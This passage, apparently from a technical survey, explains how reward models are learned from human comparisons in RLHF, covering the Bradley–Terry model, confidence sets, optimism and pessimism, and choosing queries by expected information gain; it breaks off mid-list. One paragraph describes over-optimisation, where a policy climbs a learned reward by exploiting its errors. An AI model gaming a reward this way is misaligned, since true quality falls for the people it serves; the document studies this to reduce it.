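# Information Gain and Pessimism in Learning Reward Models from Human Feedback

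## Learning a reward from noisy comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores a response by how much the evaluator seems to value it. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

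People compare only a small fraction of the responses a language model could write, and they do not answer consistently. The learned reward is therefore uncertain, and more uncertain for some responses than for others. A learning algorithm can favor the uncertain responses, because they may be better than any it has found so far, or avoid them, because they may be worse than estimated. Both approaches have a mathematical literature, and both start from the same account of how to infer a reward from comparisons.

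### The training steps

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern form of RLHF to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by asking people to choose between clips of play. ChatGPT later made the method famous. Developers now use it on language models after pretraining, along with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. RLHF covers qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style.

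The process starts with a model already trained to follow instructions, called the reference policy. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The model samples two or more responses to each of many prompts, and an evaluator compares them. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the policy to earn a high reward. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for training the policy.

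A single comparison provides very little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The evaluator preferred the second answer, and the label records only that preference. Other comparisons are needed to determine whether the name, the caveat or the fuller sentence led to the choice.

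In the last step, the policy π does not simply maximise the learned reward r. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response that π writes, and π_ref the reference policy. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over responses from the trained policy, the logarithm of how much likelier that policy makes them than the reference policy did. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the trained policy favours text that the reference policy would hardly ever write. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began. Many other restraints have come and gone, but Lambert finds the KL penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

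Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, a one-point lead in reward over another response multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The same exponential applies to errors in the reward, so if the reward model overrates a response by half a point at β = 0.1, that response becomes about 150 times more likely than it should be, relative to one scored correctly.

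Over-optimisation is the fall in true quality when training pushes a policy too far towards a high learned reward. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer produced gains on the other. Both reward models were fitted to judgements from the same pool, so at least part of the gap must come from errors specific to the one used for training. Liu and colleagues explain that good average accuracy does not prevent over-optimisation, because the optimiser searches for high scores and some of the highest scores result from the reward model's errors.

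### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward to choices requires a noise model, an assumed probability of each answer given the true rewards. Nearly all the work on RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(evaluator prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. At a reward gap of 0, the evaluator picks A half the time. At a gap of 1 the probability is 0.73, and at a gap of 3 it is 0.95, so the evaluator still picks the worse response about once in twenty. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so doubling the gap from 3 to 6 only raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.998. Comparisons between a very good and a very bad response therefore give little information about the size of the gap. Real evaluators depart from the curve in several ways, but the standard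 guarantees assume that they follow it.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves each probability unchanged, and no number of comparisons could reveal the shift. When every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the shift can differ from prompt to prompt. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in general and points out that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data are infinite. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if the evaluator follows this noise model and sees everything that happened, the choice probabilities determine the total reward of each course of events up to a constant, and that this constant does not change which policy is best.

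One common way to estimate the uncertainty in a reward model's score for a response is to train several copies and measure how far their scores spread. But two copies can make the same prediction for every comparison while their scores differ by a constant, which inflates the estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, addresses this by adding a training term that pulls each copy's scores towards zero.

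### Fitting a linear reward

The theory is clearest when the reward is linear. Suppose a list of d numbers, called features and written φ(x, y), describes each response y to a prompt x, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(x, y), with unknown weights θ. In a language model, the features come from the last internal layer; a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 of them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) holds the features fixed and learns only the weights. In practice, developers usually adjust both, which is one reason to be careful about applying the theory to real systems.

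For comparison i, let Δᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The maximum-likelihood fit picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable, which amounts to minimising

− Σᵢ log σ(θ·Δᵢ).

This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs. If a feature has the same value in both responses, it drops out of the difference, so the comparison provides no information about its weight.

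Two features are enough to see what follows. Say that one measures how humorous an answer is and the other how detailed. An evaluator has answered 400 comparisons. In 360 of them the responses differed by one unit of detail and were equally humorous; in the other 40 they differed by one unit of humour and were equally detailed. Zhu and colleagues summarise such data in a matrix, the average of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ over all n comparisons:

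Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

Here its diagonal entries are 40/400 = 0.1 for humour and 360/400 = 0.9 for detail, and the rest is zero. Now draw the possible weights as points on a plane, humour across and detail upwards, and mark the best fit θ̂. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipse around θ̂. It is narrow from top to bottom, where the data are plentiful, and three times as wide from side to side. (Nine times the data gives a third of the width, since widths go with the square root.)

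Zhu and colleagues give an extreme case. A prompt has two possible responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them has a difference of (0, 1) or its negative, so the weight on the first feature could be anything, and the ellipse becomes an infinite strip. This doesn't matter as long as the policy only chooses between those two responses. But if training leads the policy to a third response with a different first feature, that response's score depends on the weight that the data left undetermined.

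The ellipse is the confidence set: the collection of reward functions that remain plausible given the data, built to contain the true one with high probability. Formally it holds every θ that satisfies

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ − θ̂) ≤ f²

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small positive number that stops the set from stretching to infinity. The radius f shrinks roughly as √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons; the constants in front depend on the noise model. Zhu and colleagues prove that the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, for any failure probability δ one cares to choose, with a smaller δ costing a larger radius. The proof needs the evaluator to follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward to be linear in the given features. If either assumption fails, the set may be small and in the wrong place.

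A confidence set over weights gives an interval for the value of any response. If a response differs from some baseline by z in its features, its estimated advantage is z·θ̂, and the interval extends on both sides by f · √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z). In the example, with f = 0.3 and λ ignored, the margin is ±0.32 for one extra unit of detail and ±0.95 for one extra unit of humour. The same formula works for a whole policy, with z as the average feature difference over its responses. A policy's coverage is how precisely the collected comparisons determine its value. The comparisons in the example cover a policy of detailed answers well but a policy of jokes poorly.

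### Uncertainty about the reward and noise in the answer

A reward model may predict a 50% chance of either answer for two different reasons. If two summaries are nearly identical and the learner has plenty of data on similar cases, it is certain that the reward gap is zero, and the evaluator's answer is a coin toss. If two replies answer a legal question of a kind that doesn't appear in the data, the learner may assign equal probability to the first reply being 3 points better and 3 points worse. The prediction is again 50%, but the evaluator will probably have a clear preference.

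The uncertainty about the summaries is answer noise, the randomness that would remain even if the true reward were known. The uncertainty about the legal question is mostly epistemic, meaning that it concerns the reward itself and more data could remove it. *RewardUQ* sets out a standard way to separate the two. If the answer is coded as 1 or 0, its total variance is the variance of the predicted probability across the plausible rewards (the epistemic part) plus the average variance of the answer once the reward is fixed (the noise). Total variance is 0.25 for both pairs, and for the summaries all of it is noise. For the legal replies, fixing the reward leaves a variance of only 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, so the remaining 0.20 is epistemic. The learner could therefore settle most of the legal question with one answer from the evaluator, but would learn nothing new from even a thousand more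 answers about the summaries.

Answer noise is substantial in practice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use what they remember about a user, asked ten participants to repeat comparisons they had made three days earlier. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 58.6% (17 of 29) of those where they had first judged one response only "slightly better". If we ignore ties and assume that all pairs had the same reward gap, 68% agreement roughly corresponds to picking the better response 80% of the time, which is a gap of about 1.4 under Bradley–Terry. The sample is small, and some participants may have changed their minds, but answers were less stable for close pairs, as the logistic curve predicts.

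### Fixed data, online learning and the choice between them

How much the epistemic part matters, and what to do about it, depends on whether the learner can ask for more data. In fixed-data learning, also called offline learning, the comparisons already exist and the learner returns one policy at the end. The usual measure of success is suboptimality, the value lost by that one policy:

SubOpt(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

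where J is a policy's average true reward and π* is the best policy. In online learning the learner acts in rounds: it chooses responses, receives an answer, updates its estimate and goes again. Here the measure is regret, the value lost over all T rounds together, which *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) writes for the Bradley–Terry case as the sum of J(π*) − J(π_t) over rounds t = 1 to T. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) defines the two side by side, with regret as the sum of each round's suboptimality. It takes as the best policy the one that is optimal after the KL penalty, a common choice in this literature.

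A learner can accumulate high regret and still end with a good policy. Suppose it spends 100 rounds on responses 0.5 below the best and the next 900 on responses 0.01 below. Its regret is 50 + 9 = 59, most of it from the first 100 rounds, yet its final policy has a suboptimality of just 0.01. Whether the early trials were worth it depends on who had to read the bad responses. If paid evaluators read them, the cost is their wages, but members of the public asking about medicines could be harmed.

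In the earlier example, suppose the best-fitting weights for humour and detail are both 0.8, and a developer can make the answers either one unit funnier or one unit more detailed. The point estimates rate the two changes equally, but the confidence interval for the value of the extra detail runs from 0.48 to 1.12, and the interval for the extra humour runs from −0.15 to 1.75. An optimistic learner acts as if the most favourable reward in the confidence set were the true one, so it adds humour. A pessimistic learner values each policy by the least favourable reward in the set and chooses the policy with the highest such value, so it adds detail. A learner that can still question the evaluator could instead hold back both changes from users for now and ask about two answers that differ in humour. Zhu and colleagues note that the matrix behind their pessimistic method could also be used to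 choose such questions, by identifying the pair of responses whose difference the data cover worst.

All of these learners have the same data and the same confidence set. The pessimistic learner passes over the better, funnier answers if the true weight on humour is 1.5, and it cannot correct this mistake with fixed data. If the weight is −0.1, the optimistic learner's added humour makes its answers worse until evaluators have given enough feedback to correct its estimate.

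## Choosing comparisons by expected information gain

A learner that can still question the evaluator has to decide which two responses to show next. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward, in bits, that the evaluator's answer will bring. The learner computes this for many candidate pairs and shows the pair with the highest value. The gain is at most one bit, because the answer can take only two values, and for most pairs it is far lower.

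Much of the evidence comes from robotics, where answering questions is slow because a person has to watch the robot move first. The responses being compared are trajectories, each one a complete movement of the robot, and the reward is often a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles.

### Deriving the criterion

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability p it is

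h(p) = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to 1 for a fair coin, 0.29 for a 95% chance and 0 for a certainty. Let r be the unknown reward and a the evaluator's answer to some comparison. The learner's present belief about r has entropy H(r), and each possible answer would change that belief. The expected gain is therefore

I(r; a) = H(r) − E_a[H(r | a)].

This quantity is the mutual information between the reward and the answer. It is awkward to compute in this form, because the learner would have to update its belief about the whole reward function for each possible answer to each candidate comparison. Bayes' rule offers a way round. The ratio P(r | a) / P(r) equals P(a | r) / P(a), so

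I(r; a) = E[log₂ (P(r | a) / P(r))] = E[log₂ (P(a | r) / P(a))] = H(a) − E_r[H(a | r)].

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives this derivation and uses the last form to choose questions for robots to ask. That form needs only the entropy of a two-valued answer, and the noise model supplies P(a | r).

H(a) is the entropy of the learner's predicted answer, where the prediction is averaged over all the rewards the learner still considers plausible. It is high when the learner cannot tell which response the evaluator will pick. E_r[H(a | r)] is the expected answer noise. Image classifiers often choose questions by H(a) alone. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, warn that with human evaluators this would favour questions that people answer erratically. Subtracting the expected noise leaves only the uncertainty that an answer can remove.

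Suppose only two reward functions remain plausible, each with probability one half. The table gives the calculation for three comparisons. Two match cases from the previous section: a pair of nearly identical summaries, and a pair of legal replies in which one is 3 points better but the learner does not know which.

| Comparison | Chance of A under one reward | Chance of A under the other | Entropy of predicted answer | Expected answer noise | Information gain (bits) |
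|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar summaries | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Legal replies | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Clear favourite | 95% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The original form of the criterion also gives 0.71 bits for the legal replies, because one answer moves the belief from 50/50 to 95/5 and lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.29. In the last row, both rewards score response A higher, one by about 3 points and the other by about 1.4. The evaluator will probably pick A whichever reward is true, so the learner would need more than 18 such answers to learn as much as it does from one answer about the legal replies.

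### Volume removal and identical options

An earlier criterion, volume removal, had become a popular way to choose questions for robots. It treats the learner's belief as a cloud of possible reward weights. An answer shrinks the cloud at each point in proportion to how unlikely that answer was under those weights, and the learner picks the comparison that should remove the most. For two options, the expected amount removed works out as

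1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the predicted probabilities of the two answers. This reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever both probabilities are one half, and it has no term for answer noise. Bıyık and colleagues point out what follows: a comparison between two identical trajectories is a perfect maximum. The evaluator can only guess, both answers are equally likely, and the learner finds out nothing. Volume removal gives 0.5 to the similar summaries in the table and 0.5 to the legal replies. Information gain gives a comparison of identical options zero, the lowest score possible.

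According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stopped at a local maximum, which could be more informative than the global maximum. Volume removal still tended to produce questions that people found hard. If the speed a user prefers for a robot could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method would halve the range by asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same.

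Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated settings: an abstract control problem, a car on a road with another vehicle, a machine that tosses a capsule into baskets, and a robot arm reaching around obstacles. They drew 100 random sets of reward weights, simulated an evaluator for each, and chose every question from a pool of 500,000 random pairs. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true weights in direction. The match improved faster with information gain in all four settings. The simulated evaluators also made fewer wrong choices with information gain than with volume removal, mostly because the early questions were better, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

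In a follow-up user study, 15 people answered questions about the car and the tossing machine, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < 0.005). At the end of the car and tossing tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The groups were small, and volume removal is a weak baseline, since the optimal question under its objective is useless. The user study did not include random questions, so it cannot show how much active selection helps.

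A second user study did include random questions. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had ten people teach a robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person assigned the targets scores that the robot could not see. The reward model was a Gaussian process, which can represent nonlinear reward functions, gives a normal distribution for the reward of every trajectory, and allows a good closed-form approximation to the information gain. Each person then answered five test questions. After training on 15 comparisons chosen by information gain, the model correctly predicted 74% of the test answers (37 of 50), against 62% (31 of 50) with random comparisons. Participants also rated the resulting golf shots from 1 to 9, giving an average of 6.9 with chosen comparisons and 5.1 with random ones.

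The same people also taught a robot that chose its questions by information gain but assumed a linear reward. It predicted 62% of choices, no better than the robot that asked random questions with the flexible model, and its shots received an average rating of only 3.4. A linear reward in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so this robot kept asking about shots at the edge of its range and could never learn that someone wanted a target in the middle. The gain in bits is meaningful only relative to the rewards the learner considers possible.

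### Greedy selection and when to stop

Picking the single best comparison each time, without considering how one question might set up the next, is a greedy strategy. Finding the best whole sequence is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. Greedy strategies do have a guarantee when the objective is submodular, meaning that adding a question to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) gives the classic result that, for such an objective, the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

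*Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) notes that mutual information is submodular if the answers are independent of each other once the reward is fixed. On this basis, Bıyık and colleagues claimed in 2019 that greedily chosen questions are at least 1 − ε times as informative as the best sequence if the greedy learner asks log(1/ε) times as many. By this bound, a greedy learner would need about three times as many questions to reach 95% of the best sequence's information.

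The guarantee only covers questions fixed in advance. A learner that reads each answer before choosing the next question needs a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, which information gain lacks. It requires that no particular answer make a later question more valuable. Suppose the learner is 95% sure of one of the two rewards in the example and asks about the legal replies. The expected gain is 0.17 bits. With probability 9.5%, the evaluator gives the unexpected answer, which returns the belief to 50/50 and raises the value of asking the same question again to 0.71 bits, about four times what it was before. Averaged over both possible answers, the value of asking again falls to about 0.08 bits, as ordinary submodularity requires.

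The group withdrew the claim in its journal paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), which states that information gain has no theoretical guarantee because it is submodular but not adaptive submodular. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) likewise warns that greedy selection may not come within any constant factor of the best strategy. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) describes another problem that lacks adaptive submodularity, choosing people through whom to spread a message in a network, and observes that greedy selection often works well in practice even without this property.

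*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) bounds the number of questions in a different setting, where an evaluator labels single actions as good or bad and is right more often than not by some fixed margin. The learner asks about the action on which the plausible models of the evaluator differ most. The number of labels it needs grows with the length of the task and the square of a measure of the models' complexity, but does not depend on how close to optimal the final policy has to be. This is because the reward is either 0 or 1, so the learner can determine it exactly once it has identified the more likely label. The argument does not carry over directly to comparison-based rewards, which can take any value.

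The 2019 paper also proposes a rule for when to stop asking for comparisons. The designer gives each comparison a penalty c, in bits, to reflect the evaluator's time or the difficulty of the question. The learner picks the comparison with the largest I − c and stops when that value is negative. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated users to set the penalty at about the point where learning levelled off, then tested the rule on 100 new ones. It stopped near the best moment in every environment.

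Bıyık and colleagues present the rule as optimal, including in the journal version, but their proof assumes that earlier answers can never raise the value of a later question. The example above violates that assumption. Suppose the legal replies are the only available comparison, and each question costs 0.2 bits. Under the rule, the learner stops, because the first question would gain only 0.17 bits. But suppose the learner asks anyway, and asks again only if the first answer is the unexpected one. The first question loses 0.033 bits on average. The second has a 0.095 chance of being asked and would gain 0.71 bits, so it adds 0.095 × (0.71 − 0.2), or 0.049 bits, on average. This plan is therefore slightly better than stopping. The rule is still a reasonable heuristic, but it can stop too early when the learner is confident and wrong, which is when another question would help most.

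### Estimating information gain with an ensemble

With a linear reward, the learner can draw a few hundred plausible sets of weights and average over them. Neural reward models have far too many parameters to do this exactly. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, instead train an ensemble, several copies of the reward model that start from different random parameters, and treat the copies as samples from the belief. If copy i gives probability pᵢ to the evaluator choosing response A, and p̄ is the average over M copies, then

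I ≈ h(p̄) − (1/M) Σᵢ h(pᵢ).

The gain is large when the copies make confident but conflicting predictions. If every copy predicts 50%, both terms equal 1 and the gain is zero.

Many systems use the variance of the pᵢ instead, which is easier to compute. This is the epistemic part of the answer's variance, as defined in the previous section, so it leaves out the answer noise just as information gain does. The two measures are also close numerically when the copies roughly agree, since a second-order expansion of the entropy gives

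I ≈ Var(pᵢ) / (2 ln 2 · p̄(1 − p̄)).

For the clear favourite in the table, the variance is 0.0056 and the formula gives 0.037 bits, against a true value of 0.039. For the legal replies, the copies disagree too much for the approximation to be accurate. The variance is 0.20, and the formula gives 0.58 bits instead of 0.71. Variance still puts the three comparisons in the right order, but it can misorder comparisons whose average predictions differ, because the formula's denominator shrinks as p̄ moves away from one half. The same variance represents about 2.3 times as many bits at an average of 87.5% as at 50%, so ranking by variance undervalues comparisons with a likely winner.

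Shin and colleagues test a cruder measure of disagreement, the variance of the copies' votes, where each copy votes for the response it scores higher. If half the copies give the first response a 51% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 49%, the votes split evenly and the variance is at its maximum, although the information gain is only 0.0003 bits. In principle, this measure has the same fault as volume removal.

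It still did well in their experiments. They let the learner choose comparisons from recordings of simulated robots and vehicles, fitted the reward, and trained a policy on the same recordings. Many standard test tasks were useless for this purpose because a policy trained with every reward set to zero did about as well as one trained with the true reward. The table covers the five tasks they judged suitable. A score of 100 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did as well as acting at random.

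| Task | Random comparisons | Vote disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen tasks | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Each figure averages only three training runs, so small differences are weak evidence. Vote disagreement performed best in three tasks, information gain in one and random selection in one. The simulated evaluator always chose the better trajectory, however close the two were. Asking about near-ties therefore carried no risk of a wrong answer, which may be why ignoring answer noise did so little harm here.

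Active selection also requires a usable ensemble and a large pool of candidates. On the running task, Shin and colleagues found that it helped less when the first models had only 25 comparisons to learn from, probably because the models were too inaccurate for their disagreement to be informative. It also helped less after 100 comparisons, when the reward model was already good. They also tried a substitute for an ensemble that needs less compute, running one model many times with parts of it randomly switched off, but this often did worse than choosing questions at random. In a pilot, six people each labelled 100 comparisons in the medium maze, and the learner used 15 of each person's labels. The average score was 119.8 with random selection, 117.3 with vote disagreement and 116.8 with information gain, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. Shin and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement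 over random selection to the small pool, since few of the 100 candidates may have been much better than average.

### Information that affects the policy

A deeper problem is that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In the medium maze, after ten rounds of questions, the ensemble that used information gain predicted 82% of unseen comparisons correctly, against 69% with random questions. But the policies trained on the two rewards scored 71.0 and 71.6.

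Information gain counts every bit about the reward equally, whether or not it bears on what the policy should do. A developer gains little by learning which of two insulting answers people dislike less if no plausible policy would give either. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. The robot can take four steps, and only two routes could be the best. Both routes include a cherry and neither includes a pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn. Two queries are enough, but a learner designed to reduce uncertainty about the whole reward queries all four foods.

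Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) selects questions that help the learner choose between policies. The learner samples several reward functions from its current belief and trains a policy for each, which gives a set of policies that could plausibly be the best. It then selects the two, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in value J(π₁) − J(π₂) is most uncertain. It poses the question whose answer has the greatest mutual information with that difference, updates its belief, and repeats the process. At the end, it trains a policy on the average of the reward functions that are still plausible.

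If the belief is Gaussian, both steps reduce to comparing variances. The first step finds the pair of policies whose difference in return has the highest variance, and the second finds the question expected to leave the least variance in that difference. In the previous section's example, the weight on humour was three times as uncertain as the weight on detail, so plain information gain would tend to select questions about humour. If all the plausible policies were equally funny, humour would cancel out of the difference between them, and IDRL would select a question about detail.

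Lindner and colleagues did not ask directly which policy is best, because tracking a belief over all possible policies is intractable and separating two policies of nearly equal value is pointless. Another option would be to choose the question that most improves the expected value of the final decision. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* proves that this value is not submodular, because it can take several observations to justify a change of action. A greedy learner might therefore stop because no single question would improve the decision. Information about the difference in value between policies, however, accumulates even when no single answer would change the decision.

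The method succeeded most clearly in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement, and the learner could ask for 20 ratings. Lindner and colleagues then measured the resulting policy's regret, which is how far it fell short of the optimal policy, for a swimming robot and a four-legged one.

| Way of choosing questions | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
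|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, policies retrained 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, policies trained once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward did slightly worse than choosing them at random. This method spread its questions over the whole corridor, including places where no good policy would spend much time. IDRL first asked about clips near the starting point and moved on as its policies improved. It produced much better behaviour, even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

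IDRL's advantage was smaller in other experiments. In the driving task that Bıyık and colleagues had used, it did only slightly better than plain information gain. With neural reward models and 1,400 simulated comparisons in each of eight movement tasks, it learned faster on average and was clearly ahead in some tasks, but it did worse than random selection in a few. IDRL also took about 40 hours to run the swimming experiment, while the other methods took two or three, because it had to keep retraining its candidate policies. The extra computation is worthwhile only if human answers cost more than computation.

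IDRL also assumes that the policy will be used in the environment where the learner asks its questions. In a new environment, the best policy may depend on preferences that made no difference before. Mindermann and colleagues developed active inverse reward design to address this problem. In their example, a designer named Alice wants a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight from a sample list, a non-stop one for $7. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and nothing on the list exposes the mistake. Later, when other flights are on offer, the program books her on an overnight flight.

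In active inverse reward design, the designer picks which of a few candidate reward functions leads to the best behaviour. The method chooses the candidates by expected information gain about the true reward. For Alice, it would offer two rewards that both ignore stopovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $7 flight to both, but her choice of the $8 flight over the $6 one reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight. A method that compared only plausibly optimal flights on this list would not make this comparison.

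Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight shopping and on navigation in a small grid, using 20 questions on one training environment and evaluating in 100 new ones. Actively chosen questions led to better decisions in the new environments than either random questions or a single choice from the full set of reward functions. The designer was simulated with exactly the noise level that the learner assumed. In a further test, the true reward included interactions between features, but the learner assumed a linear reward. It became very certain and still chose badly in new environments, so low entropy shows only that the learner has settled on an answer within its own assumptions.

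IDRL and active inverse reward design reduce different kinds of uncertainty because they are designed for different uses of the reward. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, by Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, lets the designer specify the intended use with a function that scores how well two rewards agree in the respects that matter, such as how they rank trajectories in the setting where the robot will work. For each candidate comparison, the learner calculates how well two rewards drawn from its updated belief would agree, averaged over the possible answers. It asks the comparison with the highest expected agreement. Plain information gain is the special case in which the score is the log probability of a reward under the updated belief.

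Ellis and colleagues tested the idea on transfer between domains. In one experiment, the learner asked about a robot arm that feeds a patient and then had to apply the reward to a different make of arm. In another, it asked about comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and was tested on how well the learned reward scored comments on a philosophy forum. Choosing questions by agreement in the new domain beat information gain in both cases, as it did with artificial data, and the improvement reached 85% on some measures. The evaluators were again simulated, and the text experiment defined quality by random weightings of features such as sentiment and readability, not by the judgements of real readers.

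## Information-seeking queries in language model training

The robots in the previous section mostly learned from a few dozen comparisons, using a handful of features. A language model's reward model has thousands of features, and developers collect comparisons in large batches. The first tests at this scale found no benefit from asking about the most uncertain comparisons. Later methods have greatly reduced the labelling needed, though mostly in tests with simulated evaluators.

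### Choosing a batch of comparisons

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used about 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts that people had already labeled. The learner could reveal 4,096 of the labels. It repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label for the one on which predicted probabilities varied most across its ensemble. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on comparisons chosen at random.

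To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human answers with synthetic ones whose true probabilities they knew. The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its error, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best. They suspect the ensemble's models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used a larger model on the same data and found another problem. Their first learner ranked comparisons by information gain and again did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, because the learner scored each comparison as if it were the only one in the batch. In the earlier example, the comparison of legal replies is worth 0.71 bits, but a second copy in the same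 batch adds just 0.17 because the first answer already provides most of the information. Scoring the two copies separately gives a total of 1.42 bits instead of 0.88.

Melo and colleagues added a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. Their method needed 33% fewer human labels than choosing prompts at random to predict people's answers equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. This is good evidence that actively choosing prompts can work with real human answers, but they did not train a policy with the reward model.

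Another remedy is to score the batch as a whole. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a method from classical statistics called D-optimal design, which picks the batch that maximises

det( Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ )

where Δᵢ is the feature difference, as before, and p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that the evaluator picks the first response. The factor p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) gives little weight to comparisons with an obvious winner. The determinant measures how tightly the data confine the reward weights: the area of the confidence ellipse is proportional to one over its square root. One version of the method includes past comparisons in the sum. If the learner's belief about the weights is Gaussian, maximising that version's determinant also maximises the information gain of the whole batch.

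For the evaluator who had answered 40 comparisons about humour and 360 about detail, the determinant is proportional to 40 × 360 = 14,400 if p̂ᵢ is the same for every comparison. Another 40 comparisons about humour would double it to 80 × 360 = 28,800 and shrink the ellipse's area by 29%, whereas another 40 about detail would raise it only to 40 × 400 = 16,000 and shrink the area by 5%.

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing reward models in place of human evaluators. The two D-optimal rules gave the fastest learning and the least variation between runs, and they improved further with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a related design objective. Its bound on the number of labels adapts to the difficulty of the problem, whereas earlier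 guarantees mostly covered the worst case.

### Information about the best response

The first large savings came from Google DeepMind. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had a small language model, Gemini Nano, write 100 responses to each prompt, from which the learner picked two to compare. They tested four ways of choosing the pair:

- Passive sampling shows two random responses and ignores the reward model.
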